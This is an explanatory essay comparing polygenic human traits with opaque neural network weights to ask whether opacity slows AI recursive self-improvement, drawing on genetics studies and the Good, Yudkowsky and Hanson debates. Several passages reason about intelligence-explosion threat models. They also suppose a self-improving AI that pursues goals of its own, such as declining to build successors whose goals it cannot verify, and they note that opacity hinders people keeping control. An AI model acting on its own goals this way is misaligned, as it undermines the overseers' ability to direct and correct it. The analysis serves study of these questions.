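# Does the opacity of learned weights slow AI self-improvement as polygenicity slows human enhancement?

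## Polygenic traits, learned weights and self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. One old argument holds that this loop could be fast because an AI, unlike a human, can read and rewrite itself. The reply is that a trained neural network resembles a genome in which thousands of variants each have a small effect. Anyone can read the network's weights, but nobody knows what to rewrite because hardly anyone can say what a given part does. Does the resemblance hold, and if so, does not knowing what to rewrite slow AI self-improvement the way it slows human enhancement?

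### Traits with thousands of small causes

A genetic variant is a place in the DNA where people differ, most often by a single letter. Everyone has two sets of chromosomes, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of any given version. Some traits depend almost entirely on one gene. Brandes, Weissbrod and Linial (2022), in *Open problems in human trait genetics*, contrast these with complex traits, which depend on many variants, sometimes thousands, as well as on diet, illness and chance. Such complex traits are polygenic, meaning that many variants influence them, most with a very small effect.

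Suppose that height in some population depends on 1,000 variants scattered over the genome. Each comes in a "tall" version and a "short" one, equally common, and every tall copy adds 0.2 centimetres. The average person has 1,000 tall copies out of a possible 2,000, and most people are within about 45 copies of that average. Inherited height then has a standard deviation of roughly 4.5 centimetres, although no single variant can change a person's height by more than 0.4 centimetres.

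The effects here are additive: a copy of a height-increasing variant adds the same amount whatever else its carrier has inherited. Most statistical work on human traits assumes this, and Brandes and colleagues list the assumption among their field's open problems. If one variant has a larger effect when another is present, an additive estimate gives only its average effect over the people in the study.

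Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that genetic variation accounts for, or *H*² = Var(*G*)/Var(*P*), where *G* is the genetic part of the trait and *P* is the trait as measured. In the invented population, each variant contributes a variance of 2 × ½ × ½ × 0.2² = 0.02 square centimetres, so all thousand contribute 20. If the environment adds another 5, heritability is 20/25, or 80%. If everyone were fed equally well and the environmental variance fell to 2.5, heritability would rise to 89% with no change in anybody's genes. A heritability figure applies to one population at one time, and it doesn't show how many variants affect the trait or where they are.

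### Finding the variants, and adding them up

To find them, geneticists run a genome-wide association study (GWAS), a statistical search across many people for variants associated with a trait. For each variant, researchers count the copies each participant carries and fit a straight line relating the trait to the count. *A guide to computing and implementing polygenic scores in developmental research* gives the slope of this line as cov(*x*, *y*)/var(*x*), where *x* is the number of copies and *y* is the trait. Real studies also adjust for age, sex and ancestry, since groups that differ in ancestry often differ in environment too.

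With 10,000 participants from the invented population, the estimated slope for one variant would be about 0.2 centimetres, give or take 0.07. That would be decent evidence from a single test, but a GWAS amounts to about a million independent tests. To keep false positives rare, researchers require a *p*-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. Only four or five of the thousand variants would meet that threshold. To give each variant an even chance of meeting it, the study would need about 37,000 people.

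Actual height is harder. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) pooled data on 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants independently associated with height, clustered in segments that cover about a fifth of the genome. Together these variants explain about 40% of the variance in height among people of European ancestry, and 10 to 20% in other groups. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (Hawkes, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compares that 40% with a total heritability of about 80%. By contrast, the blood level of lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle, depends largely on a single stretch of DNA.

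A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Person *i*'s score is Σⱼ *β*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ, where *β*ⱼ is the estimated effect of each copy of variant *j* and *x*ᵢⱼ is the number of copies the person carries. Researchers usually judge a score by *R*², the share of the trait's variance it predicts in people outside the study that estimated the effects.

Researchers can predict a trait well even when they can't identify most of the variants that affect it. If the researchers in the study of 10,000 people above knew which thousand sites matter, a score using all thousand noisy slopes would predict about 71% of the variance in height, against a ceiling of 80%, even though they could confidently identify only four or five of the variants. The score would work because the errors in the slopes are independent and largely cancel in the sum. Without that list,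 if they added up all million slopes, the noise from the 999,000 sites that have no effect would push the figure below 1%. Practical methods therefore discard variants or pull their estimated effects towards zero. Klinkhammer, Mayr and Maj (2026), in *An introduction to polygenic scores*, describe both approaches, along with newer methods that estimate all the effects jointly from individual records.

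### Why an association is a poor guide to editing

Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so a person who carries one variant usually carries particular versions of its neighbours as well. Geneticists call this linkage disequilibrium. Suppose that variant 500 in the invented example has a correlation of 0.9 with a neighbour that has no effect of its own. The GWAS slope for the neighbour will still be about 0.18 centimetres, and if the slopes are uncertain by 0.07, researchers cannot tell from them which of the two variants is the cause.

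Either variant predicts height about equally well, so a polygenic score can use either one. A targeted edit changes DNA sites (or, in a network, weights) chosen for what they are thought to do. The difference between the variants matters a great deal for such an edit, because changing the neighbour does not affect height.

Fine-mapping means separating causal variants from the variants correlated with them. Comparing populations with different patterns of correlation helps, as does favouring variants in parts of the genome with a known function, but progress is slow. In the skin disease psoriasis, according to *Psoriasis risk allele function in activated Th1/17 cells*, earlier researchers had fine-mapped 109 association signals and were still left with candidate sets that held dozens of tightly correlated variants. Hawkes and colleagues say that the causal variant remains unknown at most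 of the locations identified by GWAS. Identifying a causal variant also doesn't reveal how it works, and Brandes and colleagues report that geneticists understand the mechanism for only a small fraction of established effects.

The remaining complication is pleiotropy, the influence of one genetic variant on several traits. If variant 500 also raises blood pressure, an edit for height changes both. Xu, Yang and Pei (2022), in *Genetic Pleiotropy in Complex Traits and Diseases*, cite an analysis of more than 4,000 GWASs that found pleiotropy in 63% of genes and 31% of single-letter variants. These percentages depend heavily on how many traits researchers examine. *Highly pleiotropic variants of human traits are enriched in genomic regions* covers 41 traits and reports pleiotropy in 23% of variants, while a study of 558 traits found it in 60%. Variants that look interchangeable can also have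 different side effects. Hawkes and colleagues found two rare variants near the gene *IGF2BP2* that are both associated with a markedly lower waist-to-hip ratio, but only one is also associated with height.

### Weights, gradients and features

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine the network's behaviour. Large language models have billions of weights or more. The network's units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, makes a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative sum with zero, and passes on the result. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass. In a language model, the input is text turned into numbers, and the output is a probability for every word or word fragment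 that might come next.

A training algorithm, not a person, sets the weights. For example, a single neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −0.3 outputs 0.7. If the right answer was 1, the squared error is 0.09. Raising the first weight slightly would reduce the error at a rate of 1.2 per unit, and raising the second would reduce it at a rate of 0.6. The pair (−1.2, −0.6) is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error changes as each weight increases. Moving each weight a small step in the direction opposite to its entry, to 0.56 and −0.27, changes the output to 0.85 and reduces the error to 0.0225.

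Training repeats this step over an enormous number of examples. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one sweep back through the layers, however many weights there are. The gradient is accurate only for small changes to the current weights, so the computer must recalculate it after every step.

Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on an already trained network, using a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers also train a model on its own successes. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the version that has most improved mathematics and coding. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and further training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. None of these procedures requires anyone to know what a particular weight does.

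Very different sets of weights can also produce the same behaviour. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings. In genetics, by contrast, a given site has the same address in nearly everybody, so a GWAS can compare people site by site. Networks trained separately from random starting points share no such addresses, though there are methods for lining up their neurons. Copies and fine-tuned versions of a single network do share addresses.

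Much of the research on understanding networks studies their internal activity, the numbers that neurons produce during a forward pass, rather than the weights. The activity of a layer with 4,000 neurons can be treated as a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French, and researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction in that space, a particular mixture of many neurons. With two neurons and a feature along the direction (0.6, 0.8), activity of (3, 4) gives the feature a strength of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Activity of (4, −3) gives it a strength of zero, although both neurons are active. Looking at neurons one at a time would miss this. Networks also appear to store more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

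Interpretability research tries to work out which features a network has and how it computes with them. Researchers train simple detectors on the network's internal activity, switch off components to see what fails, or push the activity along a direction and watch how the output changes. They are trying to reduce opacity, the difficulty of telling from the weights what a network computes and what a change to them would do. Weights can be opaque in this sense even to someone who has the file and can read every weight exactly and overwrite it instantly, much as a laboratory can now read a whole genome.

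### Four things an AI could change

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds "self-improvement" used for everything from a model that corrects its own draft to systems that carry out AI research. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write each round of improvement as *X*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = *I*⁽ᵏ⁾(*X*⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾), where *X* is whatever is being changed, Φ is the feedback on how well it does, and *I* is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. A fixed *I* can keep producing better versions of *X* for years, but the loop is recursive only when *I* improves too. Nearly all the papers Chen and colleagues surveyed describe something more modest, a system that improves against a fixed outside standard.

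What, then, is *X*? The surveys divide the possibilities in different ways, but for the comparison with genetics four matter.

An AI could change its weights by training, for example by generating solutions to problems, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning on them. It might also change them without gradient training. In weight-space programming, a language model reads, writes or repairs a network's weights without such training. Self-editing is the special case in which a model does this to its own weights or to those of a copy of itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the general idea of networks that write weights to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in the early 1990s, in which one network learned by gradient descent to set the weights of another.

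An AI system could change its training code and architecture. The architecture is the network's design, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. The training code is the program that runs the loop of forward passes and gradient steps. Both are text written by people, and other people or a language model can read them. But a new architecture usually needs new weights, so the change tends to benefit a successor rather than the system that proposed it.

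The training data can also be changed. Language models already write practice problems, grade answers and filter text to train other models or their own next version. Liu and colleagues describe R-Zero, in which a "challenger" model learns to set tasks for a "solver" and training alternates between the two. Data affects a model only through training, which changes the weights.

The tools and prompts around the model come last: its standing instructions, its memory files, the programs it can call and the code that decides when to call them. Chen and colleagues call this the harness and note that the agent can inspect and edit it. Ren and colleagues, who call it the scaffold, say changes to it are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model. Programs have also long modified their own readable code. In the early 1980s, a program called EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as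 code and rewrote them, although by Schmidhuber's account it relied on its human user to weed out the bad ones.

The four differ in generation time, the time from one version of a system, or one generation of organisms, to the next improved one. An agent can revise a prompt in seconds, and fine-tuning may take hours. Training a large model from scratch takes weeks or months, and a human generation takes decades.

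The four also differ in how much anyone has to understand about the weights, and the dispute over opacity depends on which one is meant. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, and much of the literature leaves this open. I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" of the 1960s, in which machines design better machines, would fit any of the four. A targeted edit to the weights requires some idea of what those weights do. Revising training code, data or a prompt requires other knowledge, chiefly some way of telling whether the resulting system is better. Two people could therefore agree about how opaque a network is and still expect self-improvement to run at very different speeds, if one is thinking of editing weights and the other of the next training run.

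## Three views on whether opaque weights slow self-improvement

One view is that an AI could improve quickly by rewriting itself. A second is that its weights are too opaque for this. A third is that both focus on the wrong thing, because the code and data that produce the network are what is worth rewriting. Each view comes down to a short argument, and most of the disagreement is about one or two premises.

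### An AI that reads and rewrites itself

The oldest version of the argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument requires the machine to be skilled at design, but doesn't require it to be able to inspect itself.

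Good also did not expect the machine to be transparent. He thought it would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Its builders might not need a detailed theory of meaning, since a network with well-chosen parameters would largely make one unnecessary, and they would choose the parameters by a mixture of theory and trial. Good thought they would have to know more about the brain, or about thought, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons work together, but that theory would only partly explain the machine's behaviour. He suggested connecting the neurons with tiny radio transmitters, but otherwise his description is close to how laboratories build language models now.

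The premise that an AI would understand what it is made of came later. In the mailing-list message *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that "understands its own source code" and can rewrite it. When a correspondent asked what "understand" meant for a program, Yudkowsky replied with a link to a design document. Much of the later dispute is over the meaning of that word.

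The case for seed AI rests on a contrast between evolution and design. Evolution makes small changes and keeps only those that help on their own. The genetic code, for example, uses 64 three-letter DNA words to specify 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so several words are redundant. Reassigning a spare word to a new amino acid might be useful, but it would alter every gene that contains the word, and the organism would die unless a vast number of other changes happened at once. A programmer can change a convention throughout a large program by changing every instance together. The designers of a seed AI would build it for this kind of revision from the start. While it was still weak, it would work on small components with clear measures of success that its programmers supplied, and it would take on larger ones as it became more capable.

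People have nothing comparable. An early version of the *Seed AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, points out that a person can learn mathematics but can't increase their capacity to learn.

Yudkowsky's best-known statement of why this difference matters comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* reprints (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Suppose a bond pays 10 dollars a year. If its owner spends the money, the total received grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, the total grows exponentially, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, because growth depends on what has already accumulated. In human history, evolution improved brains and brains improved technology, but technology barely fed back into the design of brains. An AI that rewrote its own cognitive algorithms would have this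 feedback, so its progress would follow some equation of the form d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*), where *y* is its ability and *f* is the rate at which that much ability produces more.

Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could solve such an equation for a real AI. He used it to explain why past trends might not continue, and why the result would probably be extreme. Either each improvement yields too little to make the next one possible and progress stops, or progress accelerates extremely fast ("FOOM"). Steady progress at a human pace would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Progress could well stop. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can process its own code once, gain perhaps 50% in speed and never gain again. EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules of thumb, also ran out of improvements. Both had full access to their own code but too little ability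 to improve it much. In the equation, an AI that can't tell which changes would help has a small *f*, however large its *y*.

Later writers made the role of understanding more explicit. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) writes that to modify itself, a mind "must understand its own architecture" well enough to know which changes are sensible. An AI's builders could meet this condition by making the AI easy to understand and giving it its own design documents. The condition might be much harder to meet for an upload, which is a human mind copied into software. Sotala also describes a cruder method, suited to either kind of mind, of making thousands or even millions of copies, changing each one differently, testing them at length and deleting the failures.

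Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists "editability" among the advantages of digital minds. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the list. In the book's example, an experimenter working with a software emulation of a brain could add neurons to one area of the cortex, or make the neurons there more excitable, and watch what happened. This would be far harder in a living brain. An emulated brain would be about as opaque as the original, so the advantage comes from being easy to experiment on and depends little on the emulation understanding how it works.

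Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI's abilities depend on machinery that it can read, copy and overwrite.
2. A sufficiently capable AI will understand that machinery well enough to find changes that make it more capable.
3. It can try the changes on copies of itself much faster than people can try changes on people.
4. Some of the changes will make it better at finding others, and the supply of good ones won't run out early.

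Conclusion: AIs will improve themselves much faster than humans can enhance themselves.

Deep learning, which produces abilities by training large networks, poses the main challenge to premise 2. One answer is that an AI could do the work of understanding these networks. Human researchers already take networks apart to find out how they work, and a capable AI could use the same tools on itself or invent better ones. In one case, researchers worked out how a small network did modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network had learned to treat numbers as angles and combine them with trigonometry. A programmer who knows this can replace the network with a line or two of code. An AI that found similarly roundabout methods in its own weights could replace them with fast, exact programs without a new training run. Another version of the answer compares understanding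 weights to predicting how proteins fold, which also looked hopelessly complicated until AIs learned to do it. AIs might learn to predict the effects of edits to weights in the same way.

If either version is right, interpretability research intended to make AI safer would also provide a way for AI to improve itself quickly. But addition is a favourable case, because it has a short exact solution and leaves nothing further to learn. Writing a poem or deciding how to tackle a new problem seems to depend on huge numbers of loose associations, which networks store rather well, and a fixed program could not keep learning. Even proponents of this approach are unsure that the extracted programs would outperform matrix multiplication on chips built for it. How much of a mind resembles arithmetic is an open question, and intuitions differ sharply.

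### Weights that nobody knows how to rewrite

The main objection already appears in the early wording of LessWrong's entry, which says that any sufficiently intelligent being could work out how to improve itself, but that neural networks "may have a much harder time doing so". This was a side remark when people still expected AI to consist of well-organised code, and it became a separate argument once neural networks were the main way to build capable AI.

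1. The most capable AIs are neural networks, and most of their abilities lie in weights that training produced and nobody designed.
2. Reading the weights doesn't reveal which changes would improve the network.
3. An AI knows no more about the meaning of its own weights than a competent outsider who has the same file.
4. The remaining way to get a better AI is to train another network, which takes a great deal of time, data and computing power.

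Conclusion: an AI's ability to read and overwrite itself won't make it improve quickly, and self-improvement will go at the pace of training.

A contrast with older chess programs supports premise 2. In such a program, the search procedure may take up a few pages of code, while the library of openings contains millions of positions. A programmer can improve the search without looking at the library. In a neural network, the same weights hold both procedures and facts, so nobody can revise the procedures while ignoring the facts. Training selects for performance, so there is no particular reason to expect it to produce tidy modules. An AI that edits itself will also presumably try to preserve some things, such as its goals, and showing that an edit has left them unchanged could require an analysis as complicated as the weights.

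On the opacity view, it seemed natural to expect an advanced AI to improve itself more easily than humans can because changing code is obviously easier than brain surgery. But the programs that people find easy to change are vastly simpler than human thought. At the level of physics, it isn't clear that rearranging matter on a disk is easier than rearranging it in a skull. Programming is easy because people have built layers of description between themselves and the machine, from assembly language up to the languages programmers use every day. They could build these layers because what they were describing was simple compared with their own minds. An AI complex enough to rival a human mind may have no such layers, in which case the ease of editing today's software doesn't show that the AI could easily improve itself.

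It is hard to find anyone who argues that an AI could easily improve itself simply because its code is easy to change. Sotala comes close, but makes understanding a condition. Still, without some version of this inference, an AI's ability to rewrite its own code is a much weaker reason to expect rapid self-improvement.

Knowing how a network was built may reveal little about how the finished system thinks. Engineers who can't read a network still know a lot about it because they chose its architecture and training objective, which no one did for a brain. But psychologists and geneticists also know quite a lot about how childhood, genes and schooling affect people, and this doesn't tell them how to make a particular change to an adult's mind. An AI with a complete record of its own training could be in the same position.

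The comparison with genes plays a small part in this argument. It illustrates the gap between knowing what shaped a mind and knowing how to alter it, and has nothing to do with thousands of genetic variants each having a small effect. Most people who argue that opacity slows self-improvement don't mention genetics.

The physicist Stephen Hsu, in Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, comes nearest to the full comparison, since the essay covers both polygenic traits and opaque networks. Thousands of places in the genome each have a small influence on cognitive ability, and Hsu takes this as a sign of enormous room for improvement. Setting them all to the better version would, very roughly, add 100 standard deviations, or an IQ of more than 1,000. Hsu is more worried about the networks, because researchers can tune them but "the resulting structures are mysterious to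 us". Somebody might stumble on a design that works better than they can explain, but Hsu finds it hard to imagine *systematic* improvement without deeper comprehension. Hsu was writing when networks had only recently overtaken people at narrow tasks such as recognising images, and the progress since then counts against that last claim.

So Hsu sees opacity as an obstacle and polygenicity as an opportunity. The stronger thesis, that weights are hard to improve *because* they resemble a polygenic genome, combines two ideas that these writers treat separately. Opacity could slow self-improvement even if the genetic comparison fails.

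Premise 4 has consequences beyond speed. An AI that can't edit itself has to train a successor, which is more like having a child. Training the successor takes far more computing power than running the original, and it may fail. Training also requires data from the outside world, so an AI that cut itself off would soon stop learning anything new. The original must then test the successor at length to check that it is better and has the same goals. Under these conditions, no single AI pulls far ahead, and rivals with similar resources improve at a similar pace.

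Stanisław Lem imagined a race of this sort in his novel *The Investigation* (1959), in which a character describes two strategic computers, on opposite sides of an ocean, that keep growing because neither side dares to stop. Each machine first demands to be enlarged. That takes loans and steel, and if a parliament pauses to debate the loan, the other side gains the lead. The machines improve as fast as industry can add to them, and neither modifies its own thinking.

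Some people who agree that networks are opaque don't expect this to slow self-improvement permanently. Some think that a fully general AI will have to combine networks with structured reasoning, and that the important parts of such a hybrid will be readable. Others expect a slow period of a decade or two, until some program can analyse trained networks and extract what is useful in them.

### Weights as compiled code

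Another group largely accepts that weights are opaque but denies that this slows self-improvement much. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into machine instructions, which hardly anyone reads. To fix a fault, programmers correct the source code and compile it again rather than patch the instructions. On this view, weights are like the compiled instructions, and the source is what produced them, chiefly the architecture, the training code and the data. An AI that wanted to improve itself would work on those, so being unable to read its own weights would hinder it about as little as unreadable machine instructions hinder a software company.

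1. A network's weights are the product of a training process, much as an executable program is the product of source code.
2. That process consists of code, data and design choices that people or AIs can read and revise, and so do the tools around the finished model.
3. Tests on the resulting system can show whether a revision helped, even if nobody understands the new weights.
4. AIs can do more and more of this work, and better AIs will do it better.

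Conclusion: the opacity of weights does little to slow self-improvement.

Good's explosion fits this argument better than it fits the one about self-reading. A machine that designs its successor is working on a plan.

Training a network differs from compiling a program in two ways that matter for speed. Compiling usually takes minutes, far less than a large training run. Also, every instruction a compiler produces carries out something that a programmer wrote, so a person who understands the source understands the program, at least in principle. But a few thousand lines of training code can produce a model that translates French, even though nothing in those lines concerns French. The knowledge comes from the data, and nobody can predict from the code and data exactly what the network will be able to do. Fixing the source and rebuilding therefore works less well for networks than for ordinary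 software, though it still works whenever someone can measure the result.

An AI would also have a lot to improve in how networks are trained and run. Much of the computation is matrix multiplication, and an AI could look for quicker ways to do the arithmetic, make better use of the fast memory on each chip or divide the work among chips more efficiently. Such changes are comparatively safe because they speed up the calculation and leave its results largely unchanged. The gains can be large. Sotala cites a White House advisory report that performance on a benchmark production-planning problem improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000.

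An AI can also build better tools without changing its weights or training code. People are bad at solving large systems of constraints in their heads, so they wrote programs that do it for them. A more capable AI could write more of these programs, and some would help it write the next ones. The AI itself would stay the same, but the AI and its tools together would become more capable. One proposed name for this is "recursive self-empowerment".

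The self-improvement loop doesn't even require any single AI to edit itself. Suppose a laboratory has a large set of difficult tasks that a computer can grade, one of which is to design a better AI for these same tasks. Each AI submits designs. The laboratory trains the most promising, keeps several that score well and differ from one another, and lets them propose the next round. The population of AIs improves without anyone having to look inside a network, though people still tend the machines.

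Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the current form of the argument, in which the feedback loop covers the whole cycle of AI research. Future systems might choose the research questions, design the experiments, and build, test and refine the resulting models. Forethought argues from empirical evidence that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, expects diminishing returns at every level of improvement, whether in hardware, learning, code or goals. Small gains at several levels, together with the power of learning, could still add up to a mild form of superintelligence without recursion.

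The compiled-code reply faces two objections, one about cost and one about how much improvement is left to make. The population scheme above needs a full training run for each serious candidate. At 2 million dollars a run, which is cheap for a large model, several thousand runs would cost several billion dollars, and a loop that costs that much per round won't complete many rounds in a week. Some critics also doubt that many improvements remain, because engineers have already optimised the most expensive parts of training. A burst of easy gains might therefore soon level off. Neither objection depends on opacity, so someone could reject the opacity argument and still expect slow self-improvement.

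One objection is that opacity could still slow self-improvement, because an AI that trains a new network may have no way of telling what goals the new network has. Turchin lists a "parent-child problem" and a "testing problem" among the intrinsic difficulties of recursive self-improvement. An AI with goals of its own might decline to build a more capable successor because, like people building AIs, it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals. It could limit itself to faster arithmetic and better tools, which don't raise this problem. How much this would slow self-improvement depends on whether the AI has goals of its own and whether anyone seeks its consent before building a successor.

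### Where the views part

The genetic comparison supports the case for slow self-improvement only if polygenicity is what holds back human enhancement. Polygenicity makes the search for variants slow and the effect of each edit small, but it doesn't put a low limit on the total gain. In the invented population, someone with all 2,000 tall copies would be two metres taller than average, a difference of about 45 standard deviations. With *N* equally common variants of equal effect, the gap between the average and the maximum is √(2*N*) standard deviations, so it grows with the number of variants, and 5,000 would give Hsu's figure of 100. This doesn't mean a healthy person could be nearly four metres tall, and effects that add up among ordinary people may not do so at such extremes. But if human enhancement is slow because generations are decades apart and experiments on people are limited,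 polygenicity gives little reason to expect AI self-improvement to be slow, since AI doesn't face the first constraint and is less subject to the second.

Opacity also differs from diffuseness, though people often confuse the two. If one small group of weights controls an ability and nobody knows which group it is, the network is opaque but not diffuse. Height would still be diffuse, but no longer opaque, if geneticists knew the exact effect of all thousand height variants. The difference matters when an AI edits itself. If an ability is concentrated, the AI has to find the right weights, but a small change to them might then have a large effect. Changing a diffuse ability takes many coordinated edits, which is hard for a person working from a list but routine for gradient descent.

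Premise 2 of the self-reading argument depends on whether models can understand weights, which experiments can test. Being the object of one's own study probably adds little to the difficulty. Rabbit brains baffle people in many of the same ways as human brains do, because of how evolution built them and how hard they are to probe. A model that examines a copy of itself is likewise studying an object, and it can run the copy any number of times. The popular claim that nothing can fully understand itself therefore proves less than it seems to. Complexity may be a bigger obstacle. Programmers succeeded because programs were simple compared with programmers. If each more capable AI is also a larger and more intricate network, it will be better at understanding networks but will have a harder one to understand, and it isn't obvious which will increase faster, its ability or the difficulty. Experiments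 in weight-space programming on other networks give a first measure of this for small cases, but a model's skill with its own weights needs separate tests.

Critics of self-editing argue that a model choosing changes to its weights by inspection would have to do better than the gradient, which takes little compute to calculate. It is hard to see how the model could get the same information without doing an equivalent calculation. But the gradient improves one network on one measure of error. It doesn't produce a better training method, and each test of a new method may take a training run.

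In the 2008 debate, Hanson discussed the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a team that produced the mouse and an early hypertext system, but these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If AI research is like that, it resembles a polygenic trait, though at the level of methods rather than weights. A laboratory would have trouble telling each of many small gains from chance, much like a geneticist with too few participants. If a handful of ideas account for most of the progress, a capable AI could progress much faster.

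Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it, and gradient descent also works without understanding. Whether self-improvement needs understanding may depend on what the improver is trying to preserve. A score on a set of mathematics problems is easy to check, so an AI that cares only about such scores can change anything and keep whatever works without knowing why. An AI that also wants its successor to share its goals has a harder job, because a successor could pass every test and still act differently in a situation the tests left out. People who want to keep control of the process face the same problem. Opacity would then slow those who want to preserve goals or control much more than those who care only about scores.

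## How far polygenicity limits human enhancement

The genetic comparison assumes that people are hard to improve because the traits worth improving are polygenic. Intelligence is the natural test case because it is the closest human counterpart to what a self-improving AI would improve. Geneticists study it through cognitive test scores and years of schooling, which is a poorer measure but appears in far more surveys.

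### What the largest studies have found

Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, ran a GWAS of schooling on 3,037,499 people of European ancestry and found 3,952 roughly independent variants. An earlier study of 1.1 million people had found 1,271. Each copy of the median variant is associated with only 1.4 extra weeks of school, and each copy of a variant at the 95th percentile of effect size with only 3.5 weeks.

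A polygenic score built from about a million variants predicted 12.0% of the variance in schooling in one American sample and 15.8% in another, a weighted average of 13.3%. Nearly tripling the number of participants improved prediction by about a fifth. The score separates groups quite strongly. In the younger sample, 71% of people in the top tenth of scores had a college degree, against 7% in the bottom tenth. But schooling varies so much among people with the same score that Okbay and colleagues say the score can't meaningfully predict how far any one person will go in school.

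Some of this predictive power comes from how people were raised. Parents who carry variants linked to education tend to have more schooling, which affects how they bring up the children who inherit those variants. Siblings share their parents, so differences between siblings are free of this effect. The same researchers studied about 53,000 people with genotyped siblings and 3,500 with genotyped parents. After they adjusted for the parents' scores, the score's association with schooling fell to 55.6% of its original size. Variance explained depends on the square of the association, so only 31% of the score's *R*² reflects the variants' direct effects on the people who carry them, or about 4% of the variance in schooling. Direct effects accounted for 68% of *R*² for a cognitive performance score and 83% for a height score.

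GWASs of cognitive ability are smaller because every participant has to take a test. A score based on a study of about 270,000 people predicts about 5% of the variance in adult intelligence, according to *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores*. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (2025) estimated missing test results from 82 related variables. This raised the sample above 450,000 and the number of associated variants from 385 to 608, and it made polygenic scores about 15% more accurate on average. The same improvement would raise a score that predicts 5% of the variance to a little under 6%.

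The schooling data also give some support to adding up effects. Okbay and colleagues searched data from 2.6 million people for variants whose second copy has a larger or smaller effect than the first. They found none, although the study was large enough to detect effects much smaller than the largest additive ones. Interactions between different variants are harder to test. Still, the additive model seems to describe common variation in schooling well over the range in which people now differ.

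### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is a form of polygenic enhancement that parents can already buy. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory. A company reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and computes polygenic scores, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. The expected benefit is

expected gain = *E*ₙ × σ × √(*R*²/2),

where σ is the trait's standard deviation and *E*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The 2 appears because siblings have only half as much genetic variance among them as unrelated people do. The formula compares the top-scoring embryo with the average one, which is what parents would get by choosing blindly.

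IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If parents choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos using a polygenic score with an *R*² of 10%, the expected gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points. If only 68% of the *R*² comes from direct genetic effects, the gain falls to a little over 4 points.

The number of variants doesn't appear in the formula, so a trait that depends on ten thousand variants responds to selection about as well as one that depends on fifty, if the scores are equally accurate. Polygenicity matters here because small effects take very large samples to estimate, which keeps *R*² low.

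Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, checked this kind of model against simulated embryos. For IQ, they randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men as if they were couples and simulated their offspring by imitating how chromosomes recombine. Their polygenic score explained 4.3% of the variance in test results. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points, and choosing the best of five, a typical number for one IVF cycle, gained about 2.5.

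These are averages, and any one child could differ greatly from them. In an example with a better score, which explains 15% of the variance, Karavani and colleagues put the selected child's IQ between 88 and 125 with 95% probability, compared with 73 to 127 without selection. Part of that narrowing comes from assuming the parents' traits are known. The child would still have about a one in four chance of being below average. The researchers also looked at 28 large families with grown children. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families.

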